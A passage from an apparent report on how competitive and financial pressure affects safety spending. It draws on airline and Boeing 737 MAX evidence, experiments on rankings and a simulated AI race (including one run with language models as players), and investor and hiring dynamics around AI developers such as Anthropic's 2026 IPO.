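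That estimate is imprecise, but the relationship was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time. This counts against the idea that good management explains both profits and safety. The effect seemed strongest at smaller airlines, and she found no clear effect on accidents at the largest, which may have had easier access to money or faced closer supervision. Fatal accidents were too rare for precise estimates, at about one per airline every six years.

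Rose also found no increase in accident risk after the United States deregulated airline competition in 1978. However, her test held profits constant, so it couldn't detect any added risk from competition lowering profits.

A later study by Peter Madsen, a management professor at BYU, covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. According to the university, accident risk was highest when an airline was close to its profit target, and fell by 7% for each 10% that its results differed from the target in either direction. Earlier studies had disagreed about whether profits made airlines safer, possibly because they looked for a straight-line relationship.

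In both Madsen's results and Caskey and Ozel's, danger is greatest when a little extra effort decides whether a company reaches its goal. This pattern also fits tournament theory, in which contestants who are nearly level have the most to lose by easing off.

### Boeing's answer to Airbus

Boeing developed the 737 MAX in direct response to the Airbus A320neo, an existing airliner with new engines that promised up to 15% better fuel efficiency. Airbus launched the A320neo in December 2010. The following month James Albaugh, who ran Boeing's commercial aircraft business, told employees he didn't expect to put new engines on the 737. He preferred a new small airplane towards the end of the decade.

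That spring the head of American Airlines reportedly warned Boeing's chief executive that American was about to order hundreds of Airbus aircraft. The airline had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade. In July it ordered 260 Airbus aircraft but also pledged to buy 100 re-engined 737s, which Boeing formally launched as the 737 MAX in August. An industry analyst had estimated that re-engining would cost about $3 billion and a new airplane about $10 billion.

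The Boeing 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and they were mounted differently, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software (MCAS) that could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor, although the aircraft had two. False readings from that sensor triggered MCAS repeatedly on one flight in October 2018 and another in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people in total. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

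The committee found that pressure to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to make extensive efforts to cut costs and protect the schedule. In 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from retesting the aircraft's electronics, and it examined cutting 3,000 hours of flight-test support and 8,000 hours in an engineering simulator. In 2013 managers rejected an engineer's request for a backup airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training for pilots. Avoiding such training was a central aim of the MAX program. Employees also planned to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing later gave the chief project engineer a stock award for keeping to the schedule.

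Other findings have less to do with competition from Airbus. One of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and called the result catastrophic, but Boeing didn't tell the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or its customers. In 2016, Boeing made MCAS more powerful without repeating its analysis of possible failures. The chief project engineer, who approved that change, told investigators he hadn't known that MCAS relied on a single sensor.

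The FAA let Boeing employees check parts of the 737 MAX's design on its behalf, and some FAA managers overruled their own experts in Boeing's favor. After the first crash, the agency estimated that without a fix there could be 15 more over the fleet's lifetime, but it let the plane keep flying.

The committee also describes similar failings on Boeing's 787, including flawed safety assumptions and weak FAA oversight. Boeing had largely designed the 787 before the A320neo existed, so such failings can occur without rivalry with the A320neo. Boeing was not short of money either. Between 2013 and 2019, it spent $43.1 billion buying back its shares, more than four times the estimated cost of developing a new airplane.

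Rivalry with Airbus best explains why Boeing put new engines on the 737, kept to a tight schedule and avoided new pilot training. It explains the reliance on a single sensor less well, because the aircraft already had a second one. Airbus had also put new engines on an older design, so that choice alone didn't make an aircraft dangerous. Congress investigated the MAX because it crashed, and aircraft built under similar pressure that never crashed don't receive such scrutiny, so the case can't show how often rivalry leads to disaster.

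### From injured workers to AI accidents

Injuries are frequent enough for a company to notice when its safety gets worse. With 10,000 workers and an injury rate of one in 27, a company would expect about 370 injuries a year. A 12% increase would add 44, more than twice the typical random variation. If an AI developer has a 1% annual chance of causing a disaster, the same proportional increase would raise it to 1.12%, or one extra disaster in more than 800 years. The developer could cut safety work for a decade and see no sign of harm, so the rarity of disasters should make cuts larger as well as harder to detect.

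Another difference is that an AI disaster could harm people outside the company, who can't demand higher pay or lower prices in return for the risk. Injuries to workers cost their employer lost output, insurance and the higher wages that people demand for dangerous jobs. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate the cost at roughly $99,000 per injury, though they advise caution about the figure. Caskey and Ozel found a weaker link between pressure and injuries where injuries cost companies more, so the effect of pressure should be stronger where outsiders bear the harm. Lawsuits and lost customers would offset only some of this.

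Official counts let inspectors, unions and analysts see which workplaces are dangerous. Nobody keeps a comparable count for the most serious AI risks, partly because the worst outcomes haven't happened. Without such a count, analysts can't provide much of the protection they seem to give factory workers, which again makes larger safety cuts more likely.

Madsen suspects, as do Caskey and Ozel, that people under pressure mostly lose sight of safety rather than deliberately trade it away. AI developers, however, often discuss catastrophe and employ people whose job is to worry about it, so they should find the danger harder to forget than companies in other industries do. This awareness may protect a safety team's budget better than it protects testing time in the last week before a release.

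The injury studies therefore probably understate the effect of financial pressure on efforts to prevent rare disasters. They may overstate its effect on efforts to prevent everyday failures, such as a model leaking customers' data, because developers quickly lose business when these occur.

Most of these studies concern pressure to meet a forecast or repay a debt, and only the Boeing case involves a named rival. Pressure from a rival could last longer than pressure from a forecast, because only one company can rank first at a time, while all of them can meet their forecasts in the same quarter, and a developer that takes the lead may lose it a month later. Pressure from a rival could also be weaker, since investors often punish a missed forecast within hours, while a slightly lower test score may do a developer little harm. The studies also compare each company's safety with its own finances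 rather than with its rivals' safety, so they are evidence about a level effect but can't show whether companies' safety spending converges.

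## Controlled experiments on ranking, rivalry and risk

Records of airlines, mines and fund managers show how people acted under pressure, but that pressure was not randomly assigned. Researchers can assign it randomly in experiments, though sessions often last less than an hour and participants' decisions rarely affect anyone outside the experiment.

### Showing professionals their rank

The fund data left it unclear whether managers who fall behind take more risk, and whether they do so for money or for pride. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2018), in *Rankings and Risk-Taking in the Finance Industry*, separated the two motives. In their main experiment, 252 finance professionals divided a sum between a safe and a risky asset in each of eight periods. One group saw only their own results. A second group also saw an anonymous table ranking them against their peers, but their rank did not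 affect their pay. A third group saw the same kind of table and were paid according to their rank. Professionals who were behind took more risk when they could see the table, and paying them for rank added little to the effect.

Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2016) reported the size of the effect in an earlier version with the same title, based on tests of 204 professionals. The participants played in groups of six, started with €90 each and could borrow to invest up to twice their wealth in the risky asset. On average they invested 87.8% of their wealth in it without a ranking, 104.1% with one, and 110.8% when rank decided their pay. The difference between the last two figures could easily be due to chance. Players in first place invested about 95% whether or not they saw the ranking. Those in the bottom three places invested 116% to 120% if they saw it, roughly 30 percentage points more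 than players in the same places who didn't know their rank.

When the same experiment was run on 432 students for lower stakes, those who were behind took more risk only when rank affected their pay, unlike the professionals. The professionals also reported caring more about winning than the students did, though the experiment can't show whether finance attracts competitive people or makes people competitive.

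A player's rank in these experiments depended partly on earlier choices, so players at the bottom may have differed from those at the top in other ways. Kirchler, Lindner and Weitzel (2020) removed this problem in *Delegated investment decisions and rankings* by randomly assigning ranks to 805 American professionals. Players in each group of six started with between $31.50 and $54, in steps of $4.50. Each then chose between a certain $2.25 and a gamble with a 75% chance of winning $9 and a 25% chance of losing $18. Both options are worth $2.25 on average. The certain payment is too small to improve anyone's rank, while winning the gamble can move a player up, and losing it cannot lower the rank of a player who is already last.

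Professionals with low ranks again took more risk than their peers. The effect was about as strong when they invested real clients' money, even though the clients bore any losses. There was tentative evidence that the effect was weaker when the professionals earned a flat fee. Of the ranking experiments, this one is the closest to AI safety, where much of the harm from a gamble would also fall on other people.

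The effect of rank on risk-taking also depends on how people got their rank. Krull, Pelster and Steinorth (2022) assigned ranks by luck, skill or effort before participants chose how much to invest in a risky asset. Participants with lower ranks took more risk, especially when the ranks reflected skill or effort. In those two conditions, participants in third place increased their risk-taking by about 17 percentage points on average. An AI developer's staff presumably see a capability ranking as a judgment of their skill.

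Participants responded to rankings even when pay didn't depend on them, which suggests that test scores could influence developers even if no job or bonus depended on the scores. But in the eight-period experiment, investing more in the risky asset was often sensible, since it returned an average of 3.6% a period, compared with 1.5% for the safe asset. None of these participants had to sacrifice safety to catch up.

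### A simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) gave volunteers a direct choice between speed and safety. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and matched them in pairs. Each participant played a company competing for "technological supremacy".

In every round, both players choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moves a player's company forward one step and Unsafe moves it 1.5 steps. If both choose Safe, each earns 1 unit, and if both choose Unsafe, each earns 2. If they differ, the Unsafe player earns 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round has a 20% chance of being the last, so a race lasts nine rounds on average and the players don't know when it will end. When it ends, the company that has gone furthest wins 100 units, worth £2, or the two split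 the prize if they are level.

Only a company that wins or ties can suffer a setback, which wipes out everything it earned in the race. The probability is

q = p × (Unsafe choices / rounds played)

where p, the maximum risk, was 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The table applies these rules to a race of exactly nine rounds and gives one player's expected earnings in units.

| Player's choices | Rival's choices | p = 10% | p = 60% | p = 90% |
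|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A high maximum risk, p, makes constant Unsafe play ruinous but hardly affects a player who chooses Unsafe just once. If the rival stays Safe, that one choice wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of a setback even when p is 90%. Players therefore have a strong incentive to go slightly faster than a careful rival at every level of risk.

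Fernández Domingos and Han registered their main hypotheses before collecting data. They expected players to choose Safe more often when p was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' general willingness to take risks, measured with a separate gamble, to predict their choices. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 55.8% of the time when p was 60% and 56.4% of the time when it was 90%. Willingness to take risks had no clear relationship with how often players chose Unsafe.

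The researchers then added the group with a p of 10%, which chose Unsafe 64.0% of the time. This rate differs significantly from those of the other two groups in a simple comparison, but not in a regression that adjusts for participants' characteristics and for the link between partners' choices. The groups also played on different dates, and their mix of participants differed. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group, 23% of the 60% group and 43% of the 90% group.

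The rival's previous choice was a much better predictor. For a player who chose Safe in the previous round and is about level with the rival, the coefficients on an Unsafe choice by the rival are 0.64 and 0.61 in the two fullest regression models. A coefficient of 0.61 means that a player who otherwise had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe has a 65% chance after the rival does so.

Part of this apparent copying may arise because some pairs play Unsafe more than others throughout. Fernández Domingos and Han's preregistered analysis accounts for this possibility. In that model, the coefficient falls to 0.28 and just misses statistical significance (p = 0.057), and the same player's chance rises only from 50% to 57%. Leary and Roberts faced a larger version of this reflection problem with companies' debts.

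The evidence for the title's claim about falling behind is weaker still. In one of the two fullest models, players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often, with a coefficient of −0.30 per step (p = 0.048). The other model, which differs only in leaving out the player's first choice of the race, gives a nonsignificant coefficient of −0.24 (p = 0.113). Both coefficients apply only to rounds after both players chose Safe. If the player had just chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, the first model's estimates imply a slight effect in the opposite direction. The researchers explored all these patterns after their registered hypotheses had failed, and they caution against interpreting them as causal. Position is especially hard to interpret because players get ahead by choosing Unsafe.

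They also built a model in which players imitate strategies that earn more. It allows four strategies: always Safe, always Unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last choice but start differently. The model fits the data best when earnings barely influence imitation. In that version, when players compare two strategies and one earns 50 units more (half the prize), it has a 62% chance of being copied, compared with 50% if earnings had no effect. Because the best fit requires so much randomness, the model gives little support to any particular explanation of why people chose Unsafe.

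Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether rivalry increased Unsafe play. That would require a comparison group whose members each raced alone against a fixed target. The setback also harmed only the player who had taken the risk, whereas most formal race models include a disaster that harms everyone. The experiment shows that ordinary people accept considerable private risk for speed, since about 58% of choices were Unsafe even though a player could lose everything by making them. Its evidence that they match a rival's carelessness is only suggestive.

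### Language models as players

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, ran the same race with AI language models in place of people. They tested seven models in two-player races and compared the models' first five rounds with those of the human players, who chose Unsafe 56% of the time.

OpenAI's GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17% of the time, compared with 22% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and 33% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-nano chose it 54% of the time, close to the human average. Three Google models (Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Flash-Lite and 3.5 Flash-Lite) ranged from 73% to 83%.

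Most of the models also played in only a few ways. When Pham and colleagues grouped all the players by their sequences of moves, they found eleven common patterns. People displayed all eleven, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three and all of Claude Opus 5's fell into two. The human sample was more than five times as large as each model's, which made it easier to cover every pattern, but that can hardly explain such a large difference. Claude Opus 5 also responded to risk far more sharply than people did, choosing Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when it was 90%.

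The published comparison of races with three, four and five companies used only two models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16%, 27% and 22% of the time respectively, and GPT-5.4-nano 84%, 87% and 84%. Neither rate rose steadily with the number of companies. The comparison is a poor test of group size because adding companies also changed the payoffs and lengthened the instructions, and each combination of model, risk level and group size had only ten races.

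In these larger races, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead, which looks like a fear of falling behind. But when the instructions described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, the pattern reversed, and it chose Unsafe 50% of the time in last place and 63% in the lead. Pham and colleagues suspect the reversal arises because frequent Unsafe play puts a company in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

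These results are very weak evidence about human executives. Changing the description of the executive from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, whereas people's measured willingness to take risks had almost no relationship with how they played. Models may also fail to follow the game. In a separate test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano's resemblance to the human average therefore doesn't justify using it as a stand-in for people, and the human experiment remains the better guide despite its faults.

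### Telling households what their neighbours use

The race experiments have no published norm, so they can't show whether people who are doing better than their peers slip back towards them. Schultz, Nolan and colleagues (2007) addressed that question in a study of household electricity use, *The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms*. They left messages on the doors of 290 homes in San Marcos, California, giving each household's recent electricity use, the neighbourhood average and some tips for saving energy. For a randomly chosen half of the households, they also drew a happy face if use was below average or a sad face if it was above. They read the meters themselves.

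The table shows average daily use in kilowatt-hours before the first message and in the week after it.

| Household | Message | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above average | Average only | 21.47 | 20.25 | −1.22 |
| Below average | Average only | 10.38 | 11.27 | +0.89 |
| Above average | Average and sad face | 20.63 | 18.91 | −1.72 |
| Below average | Average and happy face | 10.34 | 10.58 | +0.24 |

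Without the faces, heavy users cut back and light users increased their use. In Schultz and colleagues' explanation, the average acts like a magnet because people judge whether their behavior is appropriate by how far it is from what others do. Using much less than the neighbours therefore also deviates from the norm. A household that learns it uses half as much as others may conclude that it has been needlessly strict with the air conditioning.

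From the happy face, light users learned that their behavior was good as well as unusual. Psychologists call what people commonly do a descriptive norm and what people approve of an injunctive norm. When light users see both, they can take approval as a reason to stay below the average. The small increase among light users who saw the happy face was not statistically significant.

Weighting the changes by the number of households separates convergence between heavy and light users from a change in overall use. When households saw only the average, the gap between the two groups shrank by 2.1 kilowatt-hours while average use across both fell by only about 0.05, so the effect was almost entirely convergence. When the faces were added, the gap shrank by a similar 2.0, but mostly because heavy users cut back, so average use fell by about 0.6, or 4%.

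However, every household received the neighbourhood average, so the study has no untreated group. Some homes had low readings at first because the family was away or the local weather was mild, and their use would have risen anyway. Some high readings would have fallen for similar reasons. This regression to the mean can move both low and high users toward the average even if the norm has no influence.

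The happy face provides a better test because light users were randomly assigned to receive it, so regression to the mean should affect both groups equally. In the first week, use rose by 0.65 kilowatt-hours more among light users who didn't receive the face. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.45, so chance could explain that difference. Over the following three weeks, the difference was 0.88 with a standard error of about 0.43, which is just statistically significant. The evidence that approval keeps people doing better than a norm is therefore reasonably good, but the evidence that the norm alone raised light users' consumption is weaker than the table suggests.

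For AI developers, the aim is to raise the figure rather than lower it, so a developer that spends 10% of its research budget on safety and learns that its peers average 6% is in the position of the light user. Its finance chief could use that average to justify a cut, so rules that require developers to disclose safety spending could lead some to reduce it. The pull towards the average could well be stronger for a company than for a household, because a developer's rivals gain if it keeps spending more on safety than they do, while a thrifty household just has a lower bill. A happy face from a university was apparently enough to keep light users in San Marcos from using more, but a developer would probably need approval from someone who could offer it money, staff or customers.

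### An experiment with an audience

No experiment has yet had investors or employers judge players on both speed and safety. The professionals in the ranking experiments had no safety decisions to make, the players in the AI race had no audience, and the households had no rivals. A single experiment could include safety decisions, an audience and rivals.

In each group, four participants would play developers and four would play investors. In each of fifteen rounds, each developer would divide ten units between speed and safety. Speed would raise the developer's score and profits. Safety would lower the small chance of an accident. An accident would cost everyone in the group part of their earnings and cancel a donation to charity, so that outsiders bore some of the harm. After each round, the investors would divide their money between the developers and a bank account, and they would earn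 a share of the profits of any developer they backed. The researcher would assign each group at random to one of four conditions.

| Condition | What each investor sees |
|---|---|
| No comparison | The speed score of one developer |
| Speed ranking | The speed scores of all four developers |
| Speed and safety | The speed scores and safety spending of all four |
| Speed, safety and approval | The same, with a mark of approval for above-average safety |

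A lower average safety share under the speed ranking than under no comparison would show a harmful level effect. The third condition would show whether investors reward safety once they can see it, and whether developers respond. If safety shares were less spread out in that condition than under the speed ranking, that would indicate convergence. Regression to the mean couldn't explain the difference, because it would affect all the groups alike. The fourth condition would test whether approval stops careful developers from reducing their safety share.

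Two further features would address weaknesses in the existing experiments. The researcher could add random bonuses to the speed scores, so that falling behind no longer depended entirely on a developer's own choices. The researcher could also give developers different safety costs, so that their spending would start at different levels and have room to converge.

The experiment would have to be large, because members of a group influence each other, so each group counts as one observation. If groups' average safety shares had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions would require about 63 groups in each, or roughly 2,000 people in all. Students would be easier to recruit, but they ignored the unpaid ranking that influenced finance professionals, so at least some of the participants playing developers should be managers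 from technology companies. Accidents in the experiment could stay rare, as serious ones are in reality, because the researcher would measure safety spending directly.

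## How investors and researchers choose between AI developers

Unlike the volunteers in the race experiments, AI developers have an audience of investors, who decide what their shares are worth, and researchers, who decide whether to work for them. The effect of relative performance pressure on safety investment depends on what these two groups compare.

### Revenue, rank and release dates

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's revenue rose to $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but that its growth slowed and it returned to an operating loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the growth at about 45% over three months. That pace would more than quadruple revenue in a year, but he didn't consider it good and noted that Anthropic had struggled relative to OpenAI and others. Prediction markets marked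 the company down by only about 4% on the news. He thinks traders already knew that its models had lost ground to rivals' in practical quality.

Share prices also move when a rival releases a model. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, compared the market responses to two Chinese models. DeepSeek's R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning in January 2025, for a small fraction of the price. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came close to the best models in July 2026, but its price was much closer to theirs. The table gives share price changes in per cent over the few days in which markets reacted.

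| | DeepSeek R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq 100 index | −3.0 | −3.1 |
| Nvidia | −17.0 | −4.6 |
| Alphabet | −4.2 | −6.5 |
| Meta | +1.9 | −5.2 |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0 |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8 |
| Alibaba | +2.9 | −0.7 |
| MiniMax | no data | −17.1 |
| Zhipu AI | no data | −35.1 |

R1 mainly hurt Nvidia, because investors concluded that developers might need fewer chips. Kimi K3 mainly hurt other Chinese developers that sell little besides models. Zhipu AI lost more than a third of its value in two days. Its GLM-5.2 had been the highest-scoring open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download). GLM-5.2 no longer ranked first, although it was still about five times as fast as Kimi K3 and cost less than a third as much to run on the same tests.

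Taboga doesn't treat these figures as effects of the releases. Both periods overlapped with an earnings season, and the July period also included a wider drop in semiconductor shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The figures for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where thin trading can distort prices.

Stock returns around AI releases suggest that investors pay most attention to the frontier. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) compares shares that had recently moved closely with AI against those that had not. In the three days around 29 releases by frontier providers, the exposed shares gained about 1.1 percentage points more, after adjustment for the overall market. Around 36 releases by other providers, they gained about 0.3 points more. The result shows that investors watch release dates, but it doesn't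 show that they punish developers who fall behind, because many of the exposed companies don't develop models.

Analysts' scorecards compare developers directly. Before Anthropic published its prospectus, PitchBook (2026), a financial data company, calculated Anthropic's capital efficiency at 0.37, against 0.16 for OpenAI, and gave Anthropic a score of 6.5 on that measure. PitchBook scored Anthropic's governance 8.0, but expected the prospectus to move that score to between 5.5 and 8.5. The open questions were whether the company had finished changing its legal form, whether its founders would have control, and whether its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects directors, would keep its status. A developer could satisfy an analyst on all three questions with either a large or a small safety team.

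### What Anthropic told its future shareholders

A company must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before it first sells shares to the American public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states on its cover that the company must balance investors' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its public purpose, the responsible development of advanced AI.

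Anthropic warned investors that its safety measures may slow its gains in capability compared with competitors and affect its revenue growth, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). As an example, it said it had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model, for more than a month while it strengthened its defences against theft of the finished model.

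The growth rate puts a rough ceiling on the cost of such a delay. Growth of 45% a quarter is about 13% a month. If a month's delay pushed all later growth back by a month, revenue would be about 12% lower in every later quarter, or $2 billion at the third quarter's level. The true cost is probably much smaller, because a developer keeps selling its existing models and can do other work in the meantime. Still, investors who value a company on its growth have reason to dislike delays.

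Mowshowitz also infers from the filing that Anthropic expects to lose to competitors if it fails to automate AI research, and that it would slow down at the frontier only if the whole industry did. He thinks the company played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in order to sound like a normal business. If he's right, managers expected potential buyers of its shares to want less talk of sacrifice than its usual audience does.

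The commercial argument for safety is that it wins customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in a September 2026 essay that companies can succeed commercially while competing on safety. A business that lets a model write its software or handle its customers' records will suffer if the model misbehaves. It usually can't test for that thoroughly itself, so it may choose a supplier partly by reputation. A developer known for safety could charge more or lose fewer contracts to cheaper rivals.

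Anthropic's warnings are consistent with this argument too. In *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, Ortutay (2026) reported for the Associated Press that the company had told investors its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. The resulting incidents, regulation and loss of reputation could hurt the business. An investor who took both warnings seriously would want a level of safety spending between the two extremes.

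Customers reacted in both directions to a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic had refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the models. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that the dispute could lead other customers to delay or drop purchases, or to demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Consumers seemed to react favorably. Within days, Anthropic's Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store, CNBC reported. Publicity alone might have produced that rise, and people who download a free app differ from the businesses that sign large contracts.

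A prospectus is poor evidence of how large these effects are. Lawyers draft risk warnings to protect a company from lawsuits, so Anthropic might warn of losses from both too much caution and too little even if it expected neither. The training delay is better evidence because the company actually gave up time. But the theft of a model would also badly damage its business, so a developer with no interest in public safety might have made the same choice.

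### Risk warnings and public criticism

By Ortutay's count, Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its IPO filing to risks, while SpaceX devoted 38 of more than 250. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* that Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. Meta went public in 2012, so the gap is weak evidence of how it sees AI now. A company might also list many risks because it is careful or because its lawyers are cautious.

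Annual and quarterly reports allow a more current comparison. American law requires listed companies to disclose risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents in which AI caused harm with the SEC filings the companies involved made before and after each one. In half the cases, the company did not disclose that type of harm either before or after the incident.

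Filings covered the relevant type of harm for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and Alphabet's filings had already mentioned harmful content. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, a type of harm that Alphabet's filings didn't mention. Investors learn mostly about harms that could cost the company money, which limits their ability to reward safety even if they wanted to.

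Even when a filing covered the right type of harm, the wording was often vague. Of 94 matches that Allmendinger and colleagues checked, 43 rested on a sentence about the company's AI in general or about a different system. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft accounted for 36 of the 43. Investors can't use such sentences to judge which developers are more careful.

Companies began to warn of AI harms at about the same time. The share that disclosed any AI harm rose from 13% at the end of 2022, just after OpenAI released ChatGPT, to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only 6% of first disclosures of a type of harm came within a year of such an incident at the same company. While 98% came after incidents at other companies, those incidents were so frequent that Allmendinger and colleagues couldn't tell whether companies were learning from their peers or all reacting to ChatGPT. Companies' warnings have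 become more alike, but their spending on safety can still differ.

Critics can compare developers more bluntly than a filing does. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main charge was that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

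Most of these people gave up little by signing, and a list of signatures doesn't show how many investors or customers agreed. Their choice of target is still informative. Critics have more reason to attack a developer that presents itself as careful than one that doesn't, because they can accuse it of hypocrisy as well as recklessness. Such attacks could push the company to live up to its reputation or discourage its rivals from making any promises.

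### Safety news and share prices

The usual way to measure how investors respond to news is an event study. A researcher estimates what a share would have earned without the news and subtracts that from what it did earn:

abnormal return = R − (a + b·M)

R is the share's return over a few days, M is the market's return, and a and b describe how the share normally moves with the market. If b is 1.5, a is zero and the market falls by 2%, the share should fall by 3%. If it falls by 7%, the abnormal return is −4%.

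No published study appears to have applied this method to a frontier developer delaying a release for safety or losing safety staff. The nearest evidence concerns failures. Jiang and others, cited by Allmendinger and colleagues, found that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company has already disclosed the risk. This gives companies a reason to disclose risks widely, whether or not they act to reduce them.

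*How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average abnormal loss of 21% after AI incidents at five American financial companies. With so few companies, one large loss could account for most of the average. For example, a loss of 80% at one company and about 6% at each of the others would give the same result. These companies were also users of AI rather than developers, and their customers trust them with their money, so investors in an AI developer might react quite differently.

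Reuters reported that Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in one day in February 2023, after its new chatbot, Bard, gave a wrong answer in an advertisement. Microsoft had presented its own AI search service the day before. Bard's error wasn't dangerous, and investors may have been judging Google against Microsoft more than they were worrying about false answers.

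Investors and researchers can also compare developers by their safety failures. In June 2026, the US government flagged some of Anthropic's models as dangerous because of a security flaw that Anthropic called minor. An analyst told Fortune (2026) that Amazon, which has invested in Anthropic but also competes with it, would not suffer much if the leader of the race stumbled. Because rivals may gain what a developer loses, comparison can make developers more careful about failures that people will blame on them alone, but it doesn't give them this incentive to prevent a scare that lowers trust in every developer's models.

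Investors may react to safety decisions even though no reaction has been measured. Suppose a developer's shares typically move by 4% a day, which gives random movement over three days a standard deviation of about 7%. If a safety delay lowered the price by 2% on average, a researcher would need more than 90 delays to have an 80% chance of detecting the effect. Frontier developers have announced far fewer.

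Anthropic's own decisions mostly came before it had a share price. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the stock closed its first day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, although American indexes were at seven-month lows. The Center for AI Safety had published its statement a day earlier, when the stock had no market price, so nobody can calculate whether the statement cost the company anything.

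### The contest for researchers

Competition for researchers intensified in 2025, when Meta set up a new laboratory and recruited from its rivals. In June, Sam Altman said on the *Uncapped* podcast that Meta had offered $100 million signing bonuses to some of OpenAI's staff. Lucas Beyer, a researcher who moved from OpenAI to Meta, denied that he and two colleagues had received such a bonus. Altman had an interest in making Meta's approach look mercenary, and companies rarely publish individual offers, so typical pay is uncertain. Dario Amodei said on the *Big Technology Podcast* that Anthropic would not match individual offers from Meta because that would be unfair to equally skilled colleagues.

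Retention figures seem to support the view that mission matters. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in its 2025 *State of Tech Talent Report* that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way.

But Anthropic was also growing fast, and its staff held shares that were rising quickly in value. Google DeepMind, which didn't have the same reputation for putting safety first, retained almost as many people, and it reportedly barred some of its British staff from joining competitors for up to a year. The figures also predate most of Meta's recruiting drive, and they cover all employees, including many who do no research.

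Anthropic's researchers may leave after its flotation, as inventors did after the flotations that Bernstein studied. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading. Anthropic listed failure to retain key staff among the risks in its prospectus.

Safety researchers have moved in both directions between OpenAI and Anthropic. Jan Leike, who had jointly led OpenAI's team on controlling very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and joined Anthropic that month. He wrote publicly that safety had come second to products at OpenAI and that his team had struggled to get computing power. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, followed in August to focus on alignment, but left Anthropic within about six months. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic as its head of preparedness, a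 job that covers severe risks. OpenAI had advertised the job at $555,000 a year plus shares.

### Pay, computing power and mission

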